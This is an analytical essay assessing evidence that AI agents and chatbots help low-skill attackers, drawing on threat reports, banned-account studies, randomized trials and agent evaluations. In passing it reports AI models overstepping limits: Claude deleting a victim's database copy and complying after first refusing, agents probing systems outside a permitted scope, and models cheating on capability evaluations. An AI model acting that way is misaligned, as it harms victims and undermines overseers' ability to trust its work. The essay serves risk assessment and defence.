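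AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The operator used at least two commercial AI services and left attack plans, code and victims' data on a server that anyone could read. Amazon's security team could therefore see the failures as well as the successes, and judged the operator's own technical ability to be low to medium.

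The operator got into the firewalls by trying commonly reused passwords, which attackers did in bulk long before language models. AI probably helped more afterwards, when the operator stole complete password databases from several organisations. But when an exploit failed or a network differed from the AI's plan, the operator could not debug or adapt, and moved on to easier victims. Much of the AI's work was planning and writing tools, so the operator still had to make the plans work. A more capable agent might have made this somewhat easier.

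Incident responders have found agents in victims' networks too. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen agents that an attacker was running inside a customer's network in May 2026 to write and test malware. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises further cases that Gambit published in August. In one, Claude copied a stolen database to the attacker's computer and deleted the copy on the victim's server. In another, it refused to continue after recognising that it was working on a live system without confirmed permission, but later complied. It also made mistakes while trying to change firewall settings at an Australian utility.

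Public reports give less detail about other developers' models. In the Mexican case, the attackers used OpenAI's models mainly to process the data they had collected and write it up in Spanish, while Claude did most of the technical work. Amazon does not name the AI services used in the FortiGate case.

### Whether the gap between states and individuals has closed

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. The evidence for the labour part of this claim is good. One hacktivist got into 14 organisations and processed the results, and agents did nearly all the work in one of the ShinyHunters thefts. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It does not show how it reached that estimate, but Amazon independently came to a similar view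 of the FortiGate campaign.

The evidence on tools is also fairly good. GTG-1002 had to build its own coordinating software in 2025. By September 2026, anyone could download frameworks that did much of the same work, and the hacktivist used one. States may keep an advantage in rarer tools, such as the Russian group's software for breaking into iPhones. Anthropic does not report that the hacktivist had anything comparable.

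Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the same report, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats this claim, but Anthropic's cases do not establish it. The 2025 extortionist, GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were skilled operators who gained speed and scale, and even the undergraduates in GTG-10007 had relevant training. The ShinyHunters affiliates partly support the claim, because some apparently relied on Claude to understand their victims' systems. The hacktivist would be the best example if Anthropic had shown that this person was a beginner.

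The better evidence for uplift in skill comes from Amazon and Dragos, which could examine the gaps in the operators' knowledge. Both found that AI had let people do more than their own knowledge would have allowed, and both described failed attempts against better-protected systems. These cases date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. For now, they support the claim that people with modest skills can use AI to break into many poorly protected organisations, which is narrower than Anthropic's claim.

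States can use agents too, so an individual with agents can match what a state team used to do and still be behind the state. Suppose a state team could once attack ten organisations a month and a lone hacker could attack one. If agents make both ten times as productive, the hacker can now attack ten, but the team can attack a hundred, so the ratio is still ten to one. Anthropic compares what individuals can do now with what teams could do before. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger to victims, but it does not show that the gap between individuals and states has closed.

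States also have advantages that have little to do with hands-on hacking, such as additional teams, which a lone hacker lacks. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams for longer operations once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. More automation also does not necessarily mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September report.

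Even a smaller change makes it harder to identify attackers. Investigators used to treat a large, polished operation as a sign of government backing, but Anthropic now considers this unreliable. It bases its case that GTG-1002 is state-backed on infrastructure, working hours and choice of targets, and has published only part of that evidence.

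## What hundreds of banned accounts can show

Anthropic picks the cases in its threat reports because they are notable, so they are a poor guide to what most attackers want from a model. Its June 2026 study is broader, covering 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is enough to show which tasks were common, but the study has no comparison group.

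### From accounts to observations

Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. It banned other accounts for cyber misuse in the same period, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail about what the user was doing. They don't say how many they left out. For scale, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for all reasons in the second half of 2025.

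The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups techniques under tactics such as avoiding detection. They recorded 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

That is nearly 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 distinct techniques, so the total probably counts each technique once per account. Someone who asked for one piece of malware would then count the same as someone who asked for fifty. An observation also doesn't mean that an attack took place. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) explains that users either had Claude write code for a technique or had it carry the technique out. The report uses an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts.

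A single program can use many techniques, so a count of sixteen is less impressive than it sounds. A password stealer might disguise its code, switch off the antivirus software, search the disk and send out what it finds, and ATT&CK lists each of these separately. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago such breadth might have signalled a well-resourced operation, but they give no figures from before language models.

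### What the accounts used Claude for

| Use | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

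Most of this work is preparation that an attacker can do before touching a victim's network. The low figure for lateral movement has several possible explanations, and the counts do not show which are correct. Many users may never have got into a network, and others may have done the later work by hand or with another model. Claude may have refused more requests for help with lateral movement.

In the second half of the year, help with phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and help with developing malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent. Two activities that usually follow a break-in became more common: finding out which user accounts exist on a system (up 8.9 per cent) and automated data theft (up 6.2 per cent). Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and do not make clear whether the figures are percentages or percentage points. Less phishing on Claude may not mean less phishing with AI overall,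 because the Braunschweig experiment showed that small open-weight models can write lures that work, which leaves phishers little reason to risk a ban.

### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user intended harm, how technically sophisticated they were, whether they tried to evade detection, and any intelligence about them.
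- The model's contribution (up to 35 points), which Anthropic calls "vulnerability", covers how far the model could enable the harm and how the user reached it. Programming agents and direct access for software score highest, because they make automation easier.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences, as rated by automated classifiers and human investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that the score still flags incomplete cases. In their example, an inexperienced user playing with a programming agent accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread from computer to computer. Because the user has no malicious intent, multiplying would give a score of zero, but adding still flags the case. They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning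 a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

The score does not measure uplift either, because no part of it includes a baseline. The part covering the model's contribution comes closest, but it rates what the model could do for the user, regardless of whether a public tool or a hired programmer could have done the same.

The threat part can even raise the score when uplift is low, because skilled users earn more points for threat and usually need less help. In a made-up example, an experienced spy scores 30 for threat, 25 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact, a total of 80, for a break-in that the spy's own team could have managed in a few more days. A beginner gets more uplift but scores only 10, 30 and 5, a total of 45, for malware they could never have written alone.

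### Why more accounts rated medium or higher

Anthropic sorts the scores into low, medium, high and critical risk. The share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Almost all of this change was from low to medium. In the version of the data that Verizon used, fewer than 1 per cent of accounts rated high or critical, which is at most seven people or groups. One of them was presumably GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, which scored 100.

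Anthropic favors the explanation that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work. The growth was concentrated among accounts used to move through networks (lateral movement), steal stored passwords or plant web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so users seem to have changed techniques rather than added more. But lateral movement can explain only part of the rise. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it during the year, while about 94 more accounts were rated medium or higher in the second half than in the first, assuming each half had the same number of accounts.

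Better detection could produce the same pattern. If Anthropic became better at spotting live break-ins, more of them would enter the sample even if attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed, but don't estimate by how much.

The scoring is another possible cause. Classifiers supply part of the impact score, and Guru and colleagues do not say whether the same versions rated both halves of the year. A move to programming agents would also have raised scores, even if attackers' aims had not changed. This effect was probably small, because accounts that used only the chatbot scored about the same as those that used only an agent.

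The change in scores may have been small. Many accounts score close to the line between low and medium, so a small shift moves many of them across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points would raise the share above that line from 33 to 56 per cent. Any of the three explanations, or a mixture of them, could plausibly account for six points.

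Anthropic also concludes that more attackers are using AI. This is very likely true, but the sample cannot show it. The accounts were chosen for how much detail was available, so their number depends on how many the investigators could document.

### Technical skill and the score

Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled users were more worrying. They took technical sophistication out of the score and compared it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sophistication therefore accounts for only about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

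They conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a user gets. But the rest of the score still measures concern, so the correlation provides little evidence about uplift.

The measure of skill is also doubtful, because Claude did the grading. It used users' requests and use of tools to assess the expertise the work required, the operator's skill, whether the tools were custom-made, and the depth of capability. Only the operator's skill is directly about the person. A beginner whose agent writes elaborate custom malware might get a high grade for Claude's work, while an expert who gives short instructions might look like a novice. Guru and colleagues do not report how often human investigators agreed with the grades.

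Grading errors tend to weaken a correlation. If the true correlation were 0.4 and half the variation in Claude's grades were random error, the measured correlation would be about 0.28. The errors matter less for the overall ranking of accounts, which hardly changed when the researchers removed sophistication from the score.

The choice of accounts could also weaken the correlation. A beginner who gave up after a few refusals would have left little to analyse, so the low-skill accounts in the study probably belonged to the beginners who got furthest.

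The correlation gives investigators a reason not to dismiss an account just because its user seems unskilled. It does not imply that beginners succeed as often as experts or that they gain more from AI.

Anthropic also found that the least skilled users covered about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It attributes the small gap to AI doing technical work for them. This is plausible, but beginners with a downloaded attack kit might cover as many techniques without AI, and the study has no such group to compare them with.

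Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* goes further than the study it covers, which did not count successful attacks. The most relevant figure would be the number of low-skill users who got into real networks with Claude's help. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skill users used models for live operations in the second half of the year, but they do not give a number.

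### Verizon's comparison with real breaches

Unlike Anthropic, Verizon had a collection of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, from November 2024 to October 2025, so it could compare what attackers wanted from Claude with how attackers got into organisations. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and exploiting software flaws made up 32 per cent.

Phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better in their targets' language without making them more successful against organisations. It adds that fraud against individuals, which its data do not cover, may have become more successful. But a steady share is weak evidence about success, because it would also stay the same if breaches from phishing and from every other method grew at the same rate. The two datasets also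 overlap by only eight months.

Exploiting software flaws became more common and now starts 31 per cent of breaches, more than any other method. But organisations also became slower to fix their systems, with the median time to fully patch a critical flaw rising from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of slower patching.

Verizon also tested whether attackers were using Claude for unusual methods. MITRE lists known malware and attack tools and the techniques each one uses, so Verizon counted how many listed programs already used each technique the attackers wanted help with. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique that at most one listed program used, such as tampering with the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system starts.

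Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was "operational", meaning that it automated and scaled up techniques defenders already know how to detect. The data support the finding that these techniques were mainly known ones, though a method missing from ATT&CK could not have appeared in them. The data are less informative about novices, and Verizon thinks AI is putting known techniques within reach of less sophisticated attackers. Verizon also warned that AI was changing so fast that the assessment might be obsolete by publication.

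### Google's search for costly steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind drew on a larger collection, more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. They used the attempts to help choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, but did not report how many attempts had succeeded. They mainly wanted to know which stages cost attackers the most, since AI can save the most money there.

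To find out, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, such as the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The experts had to assume that a moderately skilled Google specialist would do the work without AI. The researchers called any stage that made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost a bottleneck.

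| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Theft, sabotage or other final goal | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting the flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Remote control of the malware | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These estimates supply part of the baseline that Anthropic's study lacks. If AI halved the cost of building malware and exploits, the average attack would become 18 per cent cheaper, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2 per cent. Users of two-thirds of the accounts Anthropic banned asked for help with malware, so many attackers were using AI at the stage estimated to be the most expensive.

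The estimates probably overstate the saving for ordinary criminals, who seldom build anything like Stuxnet and can buy ransomware for a few hundred dollars without using AI.

The effort that Rodriguez and colleagues measured, mainly in days of skilled work, is also that of an expert. A beginner may get stuck at a stage that takes an expert very little time, such as installing the malware properly on a stranger's computer.

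## Experiments that give novices AI help

Experiments can provide the comparison group that counts of banned accounts lack. Most use capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system and prove it by retrieving a hidden string.

### Four people and a chatbot in 2023

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ran an early experiment in June 2023, which its DFRLab described in *Hacking with AI*. Four people, three of whom had no coding experience, spent a week on two online games that teach basic hacking. In one they searched the files on a remote computer, and in the other they looked for weaknesses in a website. On each level they used either web search or ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5.

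The participants found ChatGPT much faster for small, specific tasks, such as writing a command to find a file. On harder levels, it often declined to answer their broader questions, and they struggled to notice when it was wrong. In one case, it returned a decoded string with 25 of 30 characters correct, including those at both ends, where a person would be most likely to check. One participant spent more than an hour on the wrong approach because of an incorrect answer, and called the chatbot's approachability "a false comfort".

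Four people are far too few to measure uplift. But in this experiment, as in later chatbot studies, beginners lacked some of the knowledge they needed to judge the help they got. GPT-3.5 could not run code in the experiment, so it could not test its answers and detect the wrong ones.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned a much larger experiment from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues asked 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks and randomly gave half of them access to AI. Participants were either novices or technical users.

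Each simulated attack was a chain of questions that led from the first steps to a complete operation. Together, the three chains tested network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

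On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical users. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical users 1.4 times as fast. Neither the speed differences nor most of the completion differences were statistically significant.

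AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. This fits the small effect on completion, because someone who passes the first three steps but fails the fourth has still not completed the attack. The uplift could matter more outside a trial, where a beginner who would once have given up in the first hour may now keep going long enough to learn. Eight hours is too short to show how far they would get.

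Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request. Of those, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-up messages, or about one in five of the whole AI group. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards in place, and the same people might have gained more from equally capable models that never refused. But refusals cannot explain why hardly anyone finished the harder chains, since half of the AI group had no requests refused.

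### What a trial of 157 people can detect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when AI makes no difference. Luck alone produces large gaps between small groups, so a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The smallest difference that a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly:

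2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the average success rate and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5 per cent threshold, and 0.84, from the 80 per cent chance of detection. With 78 people in each group and a success rate near one half, the formula gives 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 78), or about 22 percentage points.

| People in each group | Smallest difference a trial reliably detects, with success near one half |
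|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points |
| 39 | 32 points |
| 78 | 22 points |
| 392 | 10 points |
| 1,568 | 5 points |

Dividing the participants by skill makes the problem worse. If half of RAND's participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, so the trial could reliably detect only an uplift of 32 points or more. If AI raised novices' success rate by 18 points, a trial of that size would produce a significant result only slightly more than a third of the time. Differences are easier to detect when success is rarer, but even if only a tenth of novices could finish without AI, the trial could reliably detect only an uplift of about 25 points or more.

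A non-significant result therefore does not show that AI help had no effect. The best single estimate of the uplift is still 18 points. On the same assumption of 39 novices in each group and a success rate near one half, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 4 to plus 40 points. The result is not significant because this interval includes zero, but a true uplift of 36 points would fit the data as well as no uplift, since both are 18 points from the estimate.

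The trial provides even weaker evidence that novices gained more than technical users. Comparing two uplifts combines the uncertainty of both, so with 39 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point gap would have a margin of error of about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for a larger uplift among novices limited.

A biology trial had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a way of building viruses from genetic material. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, which is probably four people against five. The result shows no sign of uplift in completion, but with so few successes it does not rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate.

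The same applies to RAND's harder chains. Even if none of the 78 people with AI had finished one, the true completion rate could have been almost 4 per cent. That would be reassuring if one beginner tried, but less so if thousands did.

### Novices with model-written code

A trial can detect smaller effects if it records how far people get instead of only whether they finish. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, with 38 novices and eight tasks that an opportunistic attacker might try. Experts had divided each task into steps and checked that it was feasible. Some participants worked with code written by models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet.

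Over 101 attempts, the novices with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it, a statistically significant difference (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The code group also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. When the researchers instead treated each task as a separate small study and combined the eight results, they estimated a 59 per cent chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it. The interval for this estimate, 46 to 72 per cent, included an even chance.

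Completing an extra step doesn't mean completing an attack, and the average doesn't show whether a few people went from failure to success or most people got slightly further before failing. Experts had also divided the tasks into steps, which may have helped, because real beginners would have to work out the steps themselves before they could ask a model for the right code. But Che and colleagues' results suggest that safeguards would have done little to stop them at that point. The ten models they tested rarely refused the individual steps, even when the same models identified the safety concern in a separate test.

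Weaker participants gained more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their results without AI, the low group would include some who had a bad day and would probably have improved on the next task whatever help they got.

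### Whether beginners gain more than experts

Studies of reverse engineering provide better evidence that AI helps beginners more than experts. Both attackers and defenders use reverse engineering to work out what a program does without its source code. EURECOM, a French engineering school, ran a study with Arizona State University and the University of Padua in which 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed one program with AI and another without. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes much of the chance variation that comes from putting different people in each group.

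AI increased the speed at which novices came to understand the programs by about 98 per cent, bringing them level with the experts. The experts showed no significant improvement overall. They recognised standard algorithms two to three times as fast but lost time elsewhere. In about a fifth of sessions, participants investigated a problem that the model had wrongly suggested, which sometimes doubled the time they took. The experts were among those most affected.

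Data from a hacking competition seem at first to suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, ran the three-day event with 36 challenges in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed on challenges they solved, relative to human-only teams |
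|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI's speed advantage grew with a team's ranking. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. But AI's advantage in solving challenges shrank as ranking rose. The competition therefore suggests that experienced teams gain more in speed and weaker teams gain more in challenges solved, which is compatible with the other studies.

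Even this evidence is only suggestive, because Hack The Box did not assign AI to teams at random. The teams with agents may have been better from the start. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a later Hack The Box competition used agents. This may be because strong teams adopt agents sooner, because agents improve a team's performance, or both.

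Hack The Box also defined skill by a team's place in the same competition. A team of beginners with an excellent agent would count as elite, so the table does not compare experienced people with inexperienced ones. If the company took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, the elite AI group had only six teams. The ratio also falls partly because of arithmetic. When a human-only group already solves 60 per cent of challenges, no other group can solve more than about 1.7 times as many.

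The headline ratio of 3.2 also depends on how it was calculated. Hack The Box worked out a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human-only teams solved. By a simpler measure, 87 of the 120 AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 others, a ratio of about 1.6. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

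### RAND's re-test with agents

Four weeks after RAND published its trial, Sperisen and colleagues reported the re-test in which Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total and without expert instructions. The trial's evidence, which came from 2025 chatbots, therefore no longer describes the AI available. It had suggested that people below expert level could not carry out a complex attack, even with the best AI. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code now has these capabilities, and they note that a chatbot can help with the installation.

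The trial's estimates are still valid for chatbots, but they had become a poor guide to the current risk by the time they were published, because models improved faster than researchers could recruit people, run sessions and analyse results. Researchers can repeat a test of agents within days of a new release, while a trial with people will always describe somewhat older models.

No novices took part in the re-test, so it did not measure uplift for them. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, that the agent was working on the right system, and what a finished attack looked like. They also recognised when a process had hung. A beginner might stop too early, believe a false report of success, or give the agent an unclear goal. These mistakes are smaller obstacles than writing an exploit, but nobody has measured how many beginners they would stop.

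Some of the agent's results may also overstate its ability. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target. They treat this as a warning about real systems that nobody has fully cleaned up after a break-in. It also means that a model may not have solved a challenge from scratch. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how an agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right.

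The missing experiment would randomly assign novices to use either an agent or the best help available without one. If agents raised novices' success from 10 to 60 per cent, about 20 people in each group would very probably be enough to detect the difference. RAND's trial needed more people because the effect of chatbots was much smaller.

### How far agents get alone

AISI's own tests suggest that RAND's result was not peculiar to the challenges it used. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent success rate on short cybersecurity tasks that AISI estimated would take a human expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year.

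Two newer models then exceeded the trend. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. The set had no tasks longer than 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how far beyond that the models could go. AISI had also capped the computing power for each attempt, and without the cap the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a task length for them.

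AISI also runs two larger simulations of attacks on small company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers have since produced stronger models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

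These tests involve no human users, but they help show what a novice could get by giving an agent a goal and waiting. However, the agent starts inside the network, so a novice would first have to find a way in or have another agent find one.

### What an experienced person adds

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of an AI agent with 40 penetration testers (security specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission), not novices. The researchers matched the testers into 20 pairs by experience and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair access to Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a company network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

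| | Testers with the agent | Testers without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Of the people with the agent, 65 per cent got into the internal network, compared with 15 per cent of those without it, a gap large enough to stand out even with only 20 people in each group. But the highest individual score, 158, came from a tester without AI.

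The agent alone outscored the average tester with an agent but never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept working on one web application, where it found many weaknesses that led no further. One tester's agent stalled on the same application, so the tester directed it to another, which was the way into the rest of the network. If a novice would have let the agent keep working on the first application, a person's skill still matters a great deal for a deep intrusion, contrary to what RAND's re-test suggests.

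But some of the testers' most useful interventions required little skill. When one agent reported that it had run out of options, its tester told it to keep looking more widely, and it later got into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A persistent beginner might have done better. Other interventions drew on experience. For example, one tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and had the agent find out why.

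The trial cannot settle how much skill matters, because even the least experienced pair had worked on practical penetration-testing projects. A single run is also weak evidence of what an agent can do. An agent that gets into the internal network in half its attempts could easily fail on the first, which is why AISI makes ten attempts. Yu and colleagues also used a different model from RAND's and a harder, more open-ended task, with no hidden string to confirm success. Their expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings reported by testers with AI, and a novice would probably have found it harder to tell which ones were wrong.

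### Practice systems and real attacks

The targets in RAND's challenges and AISI's simulations are vulnerable and do not respond to attacks. Nobody notices a thousand failed passwords, disconnects an infected computer or changes credentials partway through. This raises success rates both with and without AI, but its effect on uplift depends on how often defenders would stop each kind of attack. Suppose an agent raises novices' success rate from 10 to 60 per cent against a passive target. If defenders stop half of all attacks, the rates become 5 and 30 per cent. The uplift falls from 50 points to 25, though the ratio is still six to one. If the agent's attacks are easier to notice, and defenders stop 80 per cent of them but only half of the others, the rates become 5 and 12 per cent, and the uplift falls to 7 points.

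Attackers who use AI agents may well be easier to detect. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, testers with AI made 505 attempts on systems they had no permission to touch, compared with 8 by testers without it. Criminals have no permitted scope, but every unnecessary attempt gives defenders another chance to see the attack. Agents could learn to avoid detection, though defenders have AI too. RAND and AISI both want future tests to include active defences, and AISI says it is adding them.

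A practice system also always contains a way in, while a particular bank or ministry might have none that an agent can find. This difference matters less to a criminal who does not care which organisation they break into. The FortiGate attacker with limited skills, for example, abandoned well-protected networks and moved on to easier ones. The re-test is therefore more informative about the many organisations that are slow to fix known flaws. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

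Motivation could change the results in either direction. Real attackers may want money or revenge, and can spend weeks on a problem instead of eight hours. They may also be less patient than study volunteers. If part of RAND's onboarding effect was encouragement, that encouragement would do little for a criminal already determined to continue, and more for someone merely curious.

Participants in an experiment also run no legal risk. Breaking into a real company is a crime, and a novice who does not know how to hide is more likely to get caught than a professional. An experiment can measure how many people could carry out an attack with AI, but not how many would try. A large rise in ability could lead to few extra attacks if most people who gain the ability are unwilling to commit a crime, or to many if agents make the crime feel easy and anonymous.

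The developer of a commercial model may also notice the attack and close the account. Open-weight models weaken this deterrent, because their developers cannot watch an attack or withdraw the model once someone else is running it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. One of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's re-test, but less well in the longer simulations. A novice would probably have to rent computers to run a model like GLM-5.2. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

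## The rise in reported attacks in 2026

If agents help people break into real organisations, the total number of attacks should eventually rise. In autumn 2026, governments and security companies in several countries reported more attacks, and many blamed AI. The reported figures range from no change to a ninefold increase, and few of the sources explain how they concluded that the attackers had used AI.

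### The British warning

In the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Victims in several sectors had described attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for authorised security tests that lets a language model run hacking tools. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers rapidly searched for flaws and tried to exploit all of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession. The damage ranged from outages to compromised systems.

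The officials wrote that attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, but that the weaknesses were all familiar and ordinary security measures would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes them as crediting the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", even though the underlying tools were not new. A framework can add capability without new tools because it can try every known method on every system, which few people have the patience to do by hand. This is volume uplift, and perhaps efficacy uplift too, since a more thorough search is more likely to find a way in.

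News accounts of the post do not give the number of attacks or explain how the NCSC recognised the use of AI. But the frameworks generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which investigators can probably use to identify many of them.

AI-assisted attacks can also rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. If attackers carry out 100 attacks a month and the number using AI goes from 10 to 40, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled but the total has not changed. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still described an unprecedented rise in incidents as a prospect for the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming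 months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The increase may have become clear only as victims' reports came in, or attackers may have adopted AI faster than they increased their attacks.

The NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Most of that year came before the first public reports of AI agents carrying out intrusions, so totals can more than double for other reasons. Earlier in 2026, Horne told a conference in Glasgow that the rate had stayed at about four a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC now traced most of these incidents to hostile governments. The count therefore shows no sign of a wave of low-skill attackers before the autumn, though it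 would miss a wave that caused only minor incidents.

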